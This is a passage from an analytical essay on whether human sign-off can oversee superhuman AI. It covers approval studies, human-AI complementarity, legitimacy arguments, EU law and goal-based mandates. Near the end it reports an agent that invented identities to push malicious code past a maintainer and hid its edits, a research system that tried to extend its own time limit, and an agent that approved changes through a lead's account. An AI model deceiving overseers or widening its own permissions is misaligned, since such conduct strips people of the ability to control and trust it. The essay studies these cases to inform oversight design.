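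Hossain and colleagues gave each of 80 volunteers one of four versions of the prompt and had them judge six safe and six unsafe requests. Volunteers who saw only a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. This fell to 43.3% when the prompt included the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when it also included the user's original instructions and a log of earlier events. It was 24.2% with the fourth version, which contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the action's consequence, for example by stating that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows.

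Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising it better is uncertain, since the estimated difference of about 8 percentage points could plausibly range from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point deterioration. Volunteers with the fourth version also took twice as long over each decision as those with the short description (33 seconds against 16), and their false alarm rate was 14% instead of 8%. Someone facing hundreds of prompts a day might not sustain this effort, particularly if almost all of the prompts were safe, whereas half were unsafe in Hossain and colleagues' study.

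When the fault depended on a chain of earlier steps, the organised version did no better than the log, and people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either. The sample is small, but it suggests that a one-sentence summary may fail when the reasoning behind it is long, as it often would be for superhuman outputs.

### Faults that look like correct work

An approver only has to read a dangerous command to reject it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), reviewers also had to understand the work. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python used an AI agent to write small functions. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied tests but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. The instructions had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

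Participants found and fixed 28 of these 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to do so, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an organisation couldn't find the bad approvals by asking its approvers how sure they were. Participants readily identified defects that made a test fail visibly.

Both attention and understanding seem to have mattered. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they didn't, though fixing it must account for some of the difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience of working with AI agents made no detectable difference. Some participants produced evidence of the defect but misread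 it, which more attention alone might not have prevented.

A recent failure appears to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

These were single functions that a competent programmer could have checked in about fifteen minutes each. The results therefore don't show how well people review superhuman work, but they do suggest how the detection rate changes as work approaches that level. If advanced programmers miss more than 40% of the defects they are able to understand, there is little reason to expect an approver to do better with work beyond her ability.

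### How using AI may erode the skill to check it

If detection depends on skill, approvers need a way to acquire it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people gradually get worse at overseeing AI agents as they do it. They build on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, and so is less prepared to step in when the machine fails. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that laws and company policies require a competent person to oversee AI, but people stay competent through practice, and AI now does the work that gave them that practice.

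Mitchell and colleagues add that fatigue worsens the problem of training that rewards approval. A tired approver is more likely to accept a plan with a fluent, easily skimmed summary, so training can favour such summaries even if no developer intends it. These summaries then make the next approver's job harder.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for its parts is uneven. Skill loss has long been documented in older forms of automation. For AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on programmers' self-reports and on early findings such as reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI. Neither directly shows that an approver's detection rate falls over months of approving. Dissanayake and colleagues support one step of the argument, finding that programming skill was associated with better detection but practice at delegating to agents was not.

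Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to overseeing agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that someone using a search engine judges a document in front of her, whereas someone overseeing an agent has to follow a plan of many steps while the agent carries it out. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. Better explanations may not solve the problem, they argue, because people seldom read explanations closely and may trust a system more for offering them.

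Their remedies treat attention as something an organisation has to manage. An approver could record her own judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation, so that it doesn't influence her. She could review a finished batch of related changes together instead of answering a prompt for each. Organisations could schedule breaks, share long tasks among several people, require everyone to do some of the work without AI, and make sure approvers don't benefit from approving an output.

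They also propose planting known errors in the AI's work to see whether the approver catches them, which is in effect what Anthropic's vendor did. Airport security staff may face a similar test when a trainer sends a fake weapon through the scanner. Planted errors let an organisation measure its approvers' detection rate instead of assuming it, and may also keep approvers alert if they are frequent enough. But somebody has to know how to make each planted error, so an approver who catches them all may still miss errors that nobody in the organisation understands.

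All these measures aim to keep an approver at her best, but even that may not be good enough if the AI is far better than the best unaided expert.

### The argument for committing in advance to defer

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in a February 2026 talk that if people are poor judges of when to overrule an AI, perhaps they should give up the power to do so. *Humans Out of the Loop* (Himmelreich, 2026) starts from a claim about *metacognition*, people's knowledge of their own thinking. Overseeing an AI well requires knowing which cases are too hard to judge alone, but people using AI advice tend to mistake hard cases for easy ones. They therefore ignore the AI and rely on their own judgement when its advice would help them most.

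Himmelreich concludes that people who recognise this weakness in themselves should commit in advance to following the AI, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens. If they don't, he argues, third parties are permitted to make the commitment for them. He limits this to some situations and doesn't propose removing people everywhere.

Himmelreich worries about approvers who say no too often and for bad reasons (false alarms, in the previous section's terms), whereas the complaint about fatigue concerns tired approvers who say yes without reading. His remedy resembles the coin toss in Hu and Lei's model, since both depend on a promise that the approver will later want to break.

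The argument works only if the AI is better in the cases that the commitment covers, and somebody has to establish that beforehand. That is feasible for medical scans or loan defaults, where the right answer eventually becomes known, but much less so for a new type of superhuman output. Conditions may also change after the commitment. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) accepts that people should often defer to an AI, but recommends that they keep checking for evidence that it is mistaken or is working outside the area where it has proved reliable. This argument for human control doesn't depend on accountability or autonomy. It also requires less than full inspection, since a doctor who can't read a scan herself could still notice that a system trained on adults is diagnosing a child.

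A commitment to defer could also include exceptions chosen in advance. For example, a hospital might follow the AI unless the AI's reported confidence is low. This improves on deferring every time only if people know something useful about the cases left to them.

### Whether people add anything when the AI judges better

*Complementarity* means that a person and an AI judge better together than either does alone. The person can be worse than the AI overall, as long as she is right in some of the cases where the AI is wrong and there is some way to tell which cases those are.

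A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI often do worse than the better of the two alone. People are more likely to improve the result when they are better than the AI, so human review looks unpromising for superhuman outputs.

Even so, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) achieved it in *Human-AI Complementarity* with an AI that was more accurate than the people. The Google DeepMind team had an AI system and human raters judge whether 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini model were factually accurate. The AI system, which had access to a search engine, was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Individual raters, recruited online, were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among several raters was right 80.6% of the time.

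Jain and colleagues measured the AI's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and checking how often it reached the same verdict. On 280 sentences, it reached the same verdict in no more than 62% of runs. The AI was right on 60.5% of those sentences, while the human majority was right on 71.3%. Letting people decide them and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

This came from keeping people away from most of the work. On the other 1,638 sentences, the figures imply that the AI was right about 92% of the time and the human majority about 82%. If people had made the final decision there too, they would have replaced many more correct answers than wrong ones. The successful arrangement in effect committed people to defer to the AI in 85% of cases. This is close to what Himmelreich recommends, except that people still decided the cases where the AI was unsure.

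Jain and colleagues then gave the raters help from the same AI and varied what it showed them. When raters saw its reasoning and verdict, they did better on sentences the AI had judged correctly and worse on those it had got wrong. When they saw only the search results and the quotations it had selected, they did better where the AI was right (79.3% against 71.3% without help) and no worse where it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). When raters with this evidence decided the 280 uncertain sentences by majority vote, overall accuracy was 91.3%.

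The benefit of this help faded with practice. In a later round with the same pool of raters, the accuracy of individuals working alone had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Sending them the sentences the AI was uncertain about still produced higher accuracy (90.3%) than using the AI alone. But the evidence no longer made a measurable difference, perhaps because raters had learned to find it themselves, and showing them the AI's verdict and confidence along with its reasoning now made them less accurate. An organisation that tested its review process only once could keep using a form of assistance that had become harmful.

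In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues applied the same idea to a wider range of tasks, including spotting deception and judging whether an agent's plan was safe. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. At least three people judged each item, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

They define two quantities. The *opportunity*, Ω, is the share of items on which the people are right and the AI is wrong. The *risk*, R, is the share on which the people are wrong and the AI is right:

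Ω = Pr(human right, AI wrong)

R = Pr(human wrong, AI right)

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, one of the models tested, was right on 65.3% of items. People were right where the model was wrong on 12.7% of items (Ω), and wrong where it was right on 15.5% (R). Always accepting the human answer would therefore have lowered accuracy to 62.5%, while someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have reached 78.0%. People had a good deal of information that the model lacked, but giving them the final say on every item would have lost more correct answers than it gained.

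Shi and colleagues also measured how much mistakes overlapped, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The overlap was 0.41 between people and an AI model, but 0.60 between Sonnet and a Gemini model. On these items, a second opinion from a person was therefore more likely to correct an AI's mistake than one from the other AI, even though the person was no more accurate. This is the best quantitative reason in these studies for keeping people involved.

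Attempts to use that advantage mostly failed. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even with the best rule for choosing between the human and AI answers in each combination, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than using the better source alone. Stated confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. Given a randomly chosen right answer and wrong answer from Sonnet, the right one had the higher stated confidence only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Rules based on confidence also can't help when the AI is confidently wrong, because those cases never reach a person.

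AI assistance made people less likely to be right on questions that Sonnet got wrong. In one method, people saw three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and each with a short justification. Their accuracy on these questions fell from 36.7% without assistance to 20.6% with it, which would cut the share of all items where the person was right and Sonnet was wrong from 12.7% to about 7%. Often the right answer was among the three and people did not choose it. A second method, in which a Gemini model divided the question into smaller ones, reduced accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong from 36.2% to 21.8%.

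The second method raised overall accuracy from 62.5% to 64.5% because people agreed with the AI more often when it was right, even though they corrected fewer of its errors. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would have thought its approvers were improving. Unassisted people recognised 89.7% of unsafe agent plans as unsafe, and the two methods lowered this to 81.2% and 84.9%.

Shi and colleagues present these results as comparisons between conditions, not as proof that assistance caused the decline. Their raters were crowd workers, and specialists might defer less. The researchers also chose tasks on which AI models had scored below 70%, so that people would have errors to correct, and they accepted answer keys that were as little as 90% accurate. Some of the 12.7% of items on which people were right and the AI wrong may therefore be errors in the key. In everyday work with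 a stronger AI, the share of such items is probably well below 12.7%.

Jain and colleagues' success and Shi and colleagues' failure are less contradictory than they look, because Jain and colleagues used a single task and an AI whose confidence tracked its accuracy fairly well, and they withheld the AI's verdict from the people they asked. Human review of selected cases seems worth paying for where an organisation can reproduce those conditions.

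### Outputs that nobody can grade

Both experiments depended on having the right answers. In Jain and colleagues' study, the answer key came from other, more careful human raters. If an AI became better than those raters at checking facts, some of its correct verdicts would disagree with the key, and the study would count them as errors. People would then appear to add information they did not have. Shi and colleagues, who required reliable reference answers for every task, write that their experiments don't establish how complementarity will behave with superhuman systems.

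Human review can raise an AI's accuracy by no more than the AI's error rate. If an AI is wrong on 1% of its outputs, reviewers can add at most one percentage point, and only if they recognise every error without rejecting any correct output. That gain might still matter a great deal if the rare errors are the most damaging ones. But reviewers will achieve less of it as they become less likely to understand those errors.

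An approver may still have the advantage of knowing what she wants, as in Kartik and colleagues' model. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than an AI in a set of cases defined by human preferences. The users in Yan's experiment had this advantage because they knew what they had asked for. But knowing what she wants doesn't help an approver find an error on page 300 of a proof.

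For superhuman outputs, nobody can calculate how often an approver has a bad output to catch, or how often she catches it, because that requires knowing which outputs are bad. An organisation could test her on easier work and extrapolate, but the evidence gives little reason to expect her detection rate to stay the same. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the share of silent defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, even though all the tasks involved short Python functions.

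### A refusal that stopped an attack

A human veto can sometimes matter a great deal even when reviewers' average detection rate is low. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the challenge and acted against real people or organisations.

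AISI's *Incident Report* describes the most serious case, in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Changes to the project need a maintainer's approval, so the agent researched the maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI has found no evidence that the incident caused real harm.

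Sign-off worked here as its defenders hope, even though the proposer was trying to deceive the approver. But the maintainer was in a very different position from Anthropic's testers, reviewing a stranger's code for a familiar project rather than the fiftieth request of the day from a trusted tool. Refusing the contribution did almost no harm, because the existing software would go on working. The malicious code was also still simple enough for a person to recognise.

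One refusal can't show how many other maintainers would have given in, but the human veto worked here, and removing it because people catch few bad commands on average would have left the attack without that check. AISI credits human judgement with preventing the worst outcomes, but says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. Its staff learned of the attack only because general security monitoring had flagged unusual traffic leaving a test machine. By then the agent had considered taking on a new identity and trying again, and a maintainer would have had to refuse that attempt too.

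## Approval as legitimate authority rather than inspection

The maintainer who refused the malicious code judged it correctly, but the refusal would have been just as valid if the code had been harmless, because changes to that project need a maintainer's approval. Some defenders of sign-off base their argument on this kind of authority, which doesn't depend on how many errors the approver catches.

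A patient who signs a consent form for a heart operation usually can't judge the surgeon's plan, yet a surgeon who went ahead without her signature would wrong her even if the operation succeeded. However, the patient signs for herself, whereas the approver of an AI's output usually signs for other people, such as borrowers or defendants. A defence of sign-off has to explain why the approver's signature should matter to those people.

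### The argument in steps

1. Some decisions exercise power over people, and those people have a claim to a decision-maker who answers to them.
2. Greater accuracy does not give anyone, human or machine, the right to make such decisions.
3. Nobody can vote an AI out of office, sue it or make it live with the consequences of its decisions. A person who signs can face all of these.
4. As long as a person can refuse, people can take power back from the AI. Otherwise they depend on its continuing to behave well.
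5. So a person with the right to refuse should approve these decisions, even if she cannot judge their content.

This argument combines premises from several philosophers, some of whom reject its conclusion. Because of its first step, it applies to an AI that decides who gets a loan or goes to prison, but it doesn't clearly cover one that proves a theorem or makes a program run faster.

### Why being right does not confer authority

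The second step comes from the political philosopher David Estlund's objection to an argument for *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know best. Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* sets out that argument. Some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produces them, and some people are better at identifying those outcomes, so decisions are more likely to be legitimate if those people make them. Estlund can accept that experts exist, but he rejects the inference from knowing better to having the right to rule. He calls this inference the "expert/boss fallacy", as *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) explains.

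Suppose an AI predicted better than any court which offenders would reoffend. A defendant could believe its prediction and still ask what gave it the right to imprison him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court took a similar view in *State v. Loomis* (2016), when it let sentencing judges consult a commercial risk score called COMPAS but not treat it as decisive. That case was fairly easy, because the court did not have to choose between human authority and a clearly superior machine. Rost cites research in which COMPAS did no better than untrained volunteers.

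Estlund's point shows that accuracy is not enough for authority, but not that it is irrelevant. Danaher himself thinks legitimacy depends on both procedures and outcomes. A respectful procedure is not legitimate if it reliably produces terrible decisions.

Danaher adapts Estlund's argument to *algocracy*, a system in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do. Public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them. Growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by making both harder. People must also be able to learn more than a system's general purpose. For example, if a tax agency uses an algorithm to choose whom to audit, taxpayers must be able to examine the factors behind its choices.

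A signature from someone who can't follow the algorithm does not meet this standard, and Danaher doubts that human review would solve the problem. Some algorithms may be too complex for any reviewer to follow. If only specialists can follow them, everyone else has to trust the specialists, which replaces rule by algorithm with epistocracy, or rule by experts. His argument therefore counts against using superhuman AI for public decisions at all, with or without sign-off. Anyone defending shallow sign-off has to drop the demand for understanding and rely on the approver being answerable and able to refuse.

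*The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a reply to Danaher, argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. Algorithms don't seem to have such duties, so standards designed for human rulers may not apply to them. But the agency using the algorithm does have duties. If it must give reasons when it stops someone's benefits, it must still give them when it uses software to make the decision.

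### Judges who could stand trial themselves

*Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) gives a reason for human decisions that doesn't depend on accuracy. It argues that in a democracy, people who pass judgment should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves. A juror could one day be a defendant, which makes a jury's verdict a form of self-rule. On this view, robot jurors would be acceptable once the legal system has robot defendants. *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) argues that this reason would hold even if machines became better by every utilitarian measure.

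But role-reversibility supports human judgment, and gives little support to a signature without it. A juror hears the evidence and deliberates, whereas a judge who signs an AI's verdict without reading it has not judged anyone, even though she too could stand trial one day.

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez add that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and that nobody can automate mercy even in principle. Mercy may suit an approver who can't inspect the AI's reasoning, because to go easy on a man who stole food for his children, she needs to know about him, not how the AI calculated his risk of reoffending. In practice, though, discretion often makes decisions harsher. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites evidence that American judges frequently override recommendations to release defendants and often treat Black defendants more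 severely than white defendants with the same risk score. If mercy is the aim, a court could let the approver make the AI's recommendation more lenient but never harsher.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility serves other goals, which AI judges might achieve in different ways. For example, if its purpose is to stop judges from being callous towards people unlike themselves, a court could perhaps test an AI for callousness directly. This reply works if role-reversibility is a safeguard, but no test of the AI could replace self-rule if self-rule is valuable in itself.

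### Whether people have a right to a human decision

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examines four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the lack of individual consideration, and wider effects on society. He concludes that none supports a general right, and argues instead for a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that takes account of due process, privacy and equality. He would still keep machines out of decisions that require moral judgment or offer nothing suitable to predict.

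Huq gives examples for and against human involvement. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and kept her from getting housing assistance until one conscientious person looked into the result. In 2018, however, Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes. With humans making the decisions instead, the city found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Flint's residents exercised the kind of power that proponents of the legitimacy argument want to protect, and some of them probably waited longer for safe pipes as a result.

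Even a right of appeal to a person can make decisions worse overall. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* describes a hypothetical case in which mostly wealthy parents appeal against their children's low grades. If the original grades were correct and human reviewers raise them, the number of errors increases.

Huq's alternative, a right to a well-calibrated decision, suits the decisions he has in mind, such as bail and welfare, because officials make many of them and have plenty of past data. Somebody can check, for example, whether people given a 20% risk score reoffend about 20% of the time. A new kind of superhuman output has no such record, so nobody could tell whether the right had been honoured. A person with the power to refuse the output might be a useful substitute, at least until a record exists.

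### When real control stays with the AI

The fourth step draws on Philip Pettit's account of freedom, which holds that someone dominates you if he has an uncontrolled power to interfere in your life, even if he never uses it, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Rost concludes from this that even a perfectly benevolent AI ruler would dominate people who could not effectively contest its decisions.

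Rost argues that a formal human veto achieves nothing if people lack the practical capacity to use it. Institutions normally have several checks, and one can work when another fails. If a central bank explains its reasoning badly, for instance, legislators can still question its governor and later appoint someone else. When an AI far outthinks its overseers, these checks tend to fail together, because people can't follow its reasons, assess its performance or mount a serious challenge without being able to evaluate what it does. The AI then has the real authority, even though a person formally approves its outputs.

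This is a serious objection, but a person can sometimes use a refusal well without being able to evaluate the proposal. A city council that can't understand an AI's plan for its traffic lights can still notice that ambulances are arriving later and go back to the old timings. That works because the results are visible and the old system still exists. Rost warns that the results may not be visible, since a much more capable AI could influence the measures people use to judge it.

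Danaher's example of an Amazon warehouse shows how people can keep the right to turn a system off but lose the practical ability to do so. Software assigns each item to whatever shelf has space, so very different products sit side by side and workers need an algorithm to plan their route. The manager may have the right to turn the software off, but workers could not find the products without it.

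Dependence of this kind can grow through decisions that people properly approve. Rost describes legislatures that see an AI do well in one area and hand it another, each time by a legitimate vote, until little is left for them to run. A crisis can speed this up if the AI acts beyond its limits and people approve afterwards because it worked. In the arrangement he analyses, the AI's authority therefore lapses unless people periodically renew it. Renewal won't help much if the organisation has dismissed everybody who could do the work without the AI, so keeping the right to refuse means continuing to pay for staff, training and older equipment.

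Rost assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job. If the AI would resist being stopped, the approver's legal authority would matter even less.

### When a signature lends false legitimacy

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful", though none of the seven defined the word precisely. Most research, he finds, suggests that people can't reliably provide the protection these policies promise. London police, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. (There are exceptions. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, managed to override many of their algorithm's errors.)

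The greater danger, according to Green, is that human oversight makes people comfortable with algorithms they should reject. Suppose a benefits agency would refuse to buy a fully automatic system that gets more than 5% of cases wrong, but accepts one that gets 20% wrong because a caseworker will sign each decision. If she catches a third of the errors, about 13% of decisions will still be wrong. Requiring her signature has then made people worse off, even though she corrects some of the system's errors.

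Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, a government agency should have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and then obtain public approval. This would largely answer his own objection, since an agency could no longer cite untested sign-off as a safeguard. It also weakens the argument for sign-off on individual cases, because the public would have exercised its authority before the first case arrived. Individual sign-off would still be useful where cases differ too much for anyone to responsibly approve them all in advance.

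### Who answers and who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The person protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software never identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever the software was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Investigators said the driver had been looking at her phone, and she later pleaded guilty to a lesser offence. She did neglect her job, but Uber had designed a job that required her to stay alert for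 hours while seldom having to intervene. Green expects human oversight in government to let software vendors and agencies push responsibility onto low-level staff in the same way.

An organisation could reduce this risk by recording what each signature covers. The form might have one line for "I have the authority to permit this" and another for what the approver checked. If a hidden fault later causes harm, the approver would answer for permitting the action, and those who built the system or set her workload would answer for the rest. She would also need to be free to refuse without damaging her career.

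This is fair to the approver, but it changes the third step of the argument. Someone harmed by a decision wants compensation and a change in the system, and a junior employee can rarely provide either. Making the organisation legally liable would serve the harmed person better than having a named signer, and it doesn't require anyone to sign each output.

### What European law requires of the person who signs

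Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises. Under the first two exceptions, people can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

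If the word "solely" in the GDPR's Article 22 were read literally, a company could avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" on every decision. Regulators have tried to prevent this. Green quotes European guidance that oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and a statement by Britain's data protection regulator that a decision doesn't escape Article 22 "just because a human has 'rubber-stamped' it". The reviewer must have the competence and authority to change the outcome.

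The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

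By the same reasoning, a person's approval may carry little legal weight if she nearly always follows the AI. But a high rate of agreement doesn't by itself prove that she relied on the AI, so a bank that wanted to show its staff really decide would need other evidence, such as how often they catch planted errors.

The EU's AI Act regulates oversight more directly. Article 14 covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Their makers must design them so that overseers can understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on that output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

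Only part of Article 14 strictly requires sign-off. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as by matching faces in security footage, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Two inattentive reviewers can still miss most errors. If each caught 13.6% of errors, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, together they would catch about 25% if their mistakes were unrelated, and fewer if they tended to miss the same errors.

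These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

Under both laws, a signature is not enough if the signer lacks the competence or power to decide otherwise. The overseer doesn't have to be able to produce the output herself, so a loan officer can lawfully oversee a model whose calculations she could never perform. The law is less clear when no available person can interpret the output correctly. Article 14 requires measures that are "appropriate and proportionate", which leaves some room for argument, but its plain purpose would count against using such a system for high-risk decisions. European law therefore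 gives little support to the view that shallow sign-off is enough. Crootof and colleagues treat the Act's 2021 draft as an example of what to avoid, and argue that lawmakers should regulate the whole system of person and machine instead of adding a person to it.

### Nuclear launch

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and made no exception for a machine that proved more accurate.

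Nuclear command also separates authority from inspection. An American president can order a launch alone, and Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president might have six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen. Launch crews check that the order is genuine but have no role in judging whether it is wise. By contrast, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had no authority to launch anything, but he helped in 1983 by correctly judging that a warning of incoming American missiles was false.

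Doubts about accuracy could explain much of the demand for human control. Nobody can test how a machine performs in nuclear wars, and waiting is usually much safer than launching by mistake. To see whether authority matters apart from accuracy, suppose a machine could distinguish real attacks from false alarms perfectly. A government would still have to decide whether to answer a real attack by killing millions of civilians. Most people would probably want a leader accountable to them to make that moral choice. But those civilians would have no say, so even here a human decision does not fully satisfy the first step of the argument.

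The example also doesn't generalize well. A president might have to decide on a launch once, if ever, and can always decline, but an engineer responsible for thousands of code changes a day has to keep approving them for her company to function.

### Who defends human authority now

Microsoft published a 37-page draft of a "Humanist AI Code of Conduct" on 14 September 2026. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the code is meant to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence and to guide the company's models from 2027. MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026) reports that Microsoft predicts in the draft that such systems will surpass people at most tasks within a decade, so the company is defending human authority over AI that it expects to be superhuman.

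THE Journal reported in September that Microsoft's draft code of conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around a rule. These rules would make a human refusal more effective, since today's agents tend to look for another route when someone turns down a request. But the code works only if training makes the model follow it, and Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

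Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, put less trust in the model in October. Nadella (2026), in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, uses "Super Intelligence" for today's advanced systems as well as future ones, and wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". He argues that a company should treat a model like a powerful employee who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control, so the limits on what it can access and do should sit outside the model, where it can't tamper with them. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, reports that Nadella's rules also include an emergency brake.

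Nadella insists that a company remains responsible for what AI does on its behalf, whatever assurances the model's developer gives. He also says people must be able to observe these systems' behaviour, test their limits and contain their actions, rather than treat them as black boxes and simply accept or reject what they propose. He agrees that authority should stay with people, but he doesn't think a final yes or no is enough to keep it there.

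## Approving goals instead of means

When an approver gives a final yes or no, the AI has already made every choice that produced the proposal. She could instead decide at the start what she wants and what the AI must not do to get it, and leave the steps to the AI. A *mandate* is an approved goal with such limits.

People who hire architects already work roughly this way. The client sets the budget and the number of bedrooms and never looks at the structural calculations, though a building inspector may. Mandates are attractive for superhuman AI because the approver states what she wants, which she probably knows better than the AI does. Garber and colleagues' computer user, for instance, did best by telling the AI which operating system she had and then letting it decide.

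### What a mandate contains

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, requires an agent with a complex task to agree on a "scope of autonomy" with its user. The scope covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, what side effects it may cause (such as spending money) and when it must stop to ask. Every scope has an expiry time, after which the agent does nothing until the user confirms a new one. Some means, including hacking, deception and acquiring resources, are forbidden unless someone explicitly authorises them. The agent may not exceed the scope even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest, and any agents it delegates to must keep to the same limits.

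OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants a business trip to London on March 15–18, with a hotel near Canary Wharf, and tells the assistant to book everything through her saved travel account. Before booking, the assistant sends her its interpretation of the request, in which she lands on the 15th and flies home on the 18th, on non-stop flights if possible, and the assistant spends at most $4,000 and finishes within 24 hours. She had not mentioned a budget or said whether she wanted to leave or arrive on the 15th (most flights from San Francisco land in London the next day). She can correct either assumption before the assistant books anything.

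A cautious user might also forbid non-refundable bookings without her permission, and forbid the assistant to write to the people she is meeting. The whole mandate would then look like this:

| Part of the mandate | London trip |
|---|---|
| Objective | Flights, three hotel nights near Canary Wharf, airport transfers |
| Forbidden means | Paying from any other account; contacting the people she is meeting |
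| Irreversible acts | No non-refundable booking without permission |
| Expiry | 24 hours after she approves |
| When to ask | If the total would exceed $4,000, or nothing suitable is available |

Suppose the agent finds non-stop flights for $2,100 and transfers for $200. If a nearby hotel costs $500 a night, the trip comes to $3,800 and the agent books it without asking. At $650 a night it comes to $4,250, so the agent has to ask whether she would rather spend more or stay farther away. If she doesn't answer within 24 hours, the mandate lapses and the agent books nothing. The agent should also price the hotel before buying the flights, because otherwise she could be left with flights to cancel.

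These limits protect her only if the agent can't change them or sign for her. Passi and Singh (2026) recall in *The Oversight Fallacy* that when Sakana AI tested a system for automating research, some experiments ran past their time limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a study of a financial technology startup that required someone other than the author to approve each code change. Of 263 changes merged under this rule, 71 were approved only by an AI agent using the technical lead's account.

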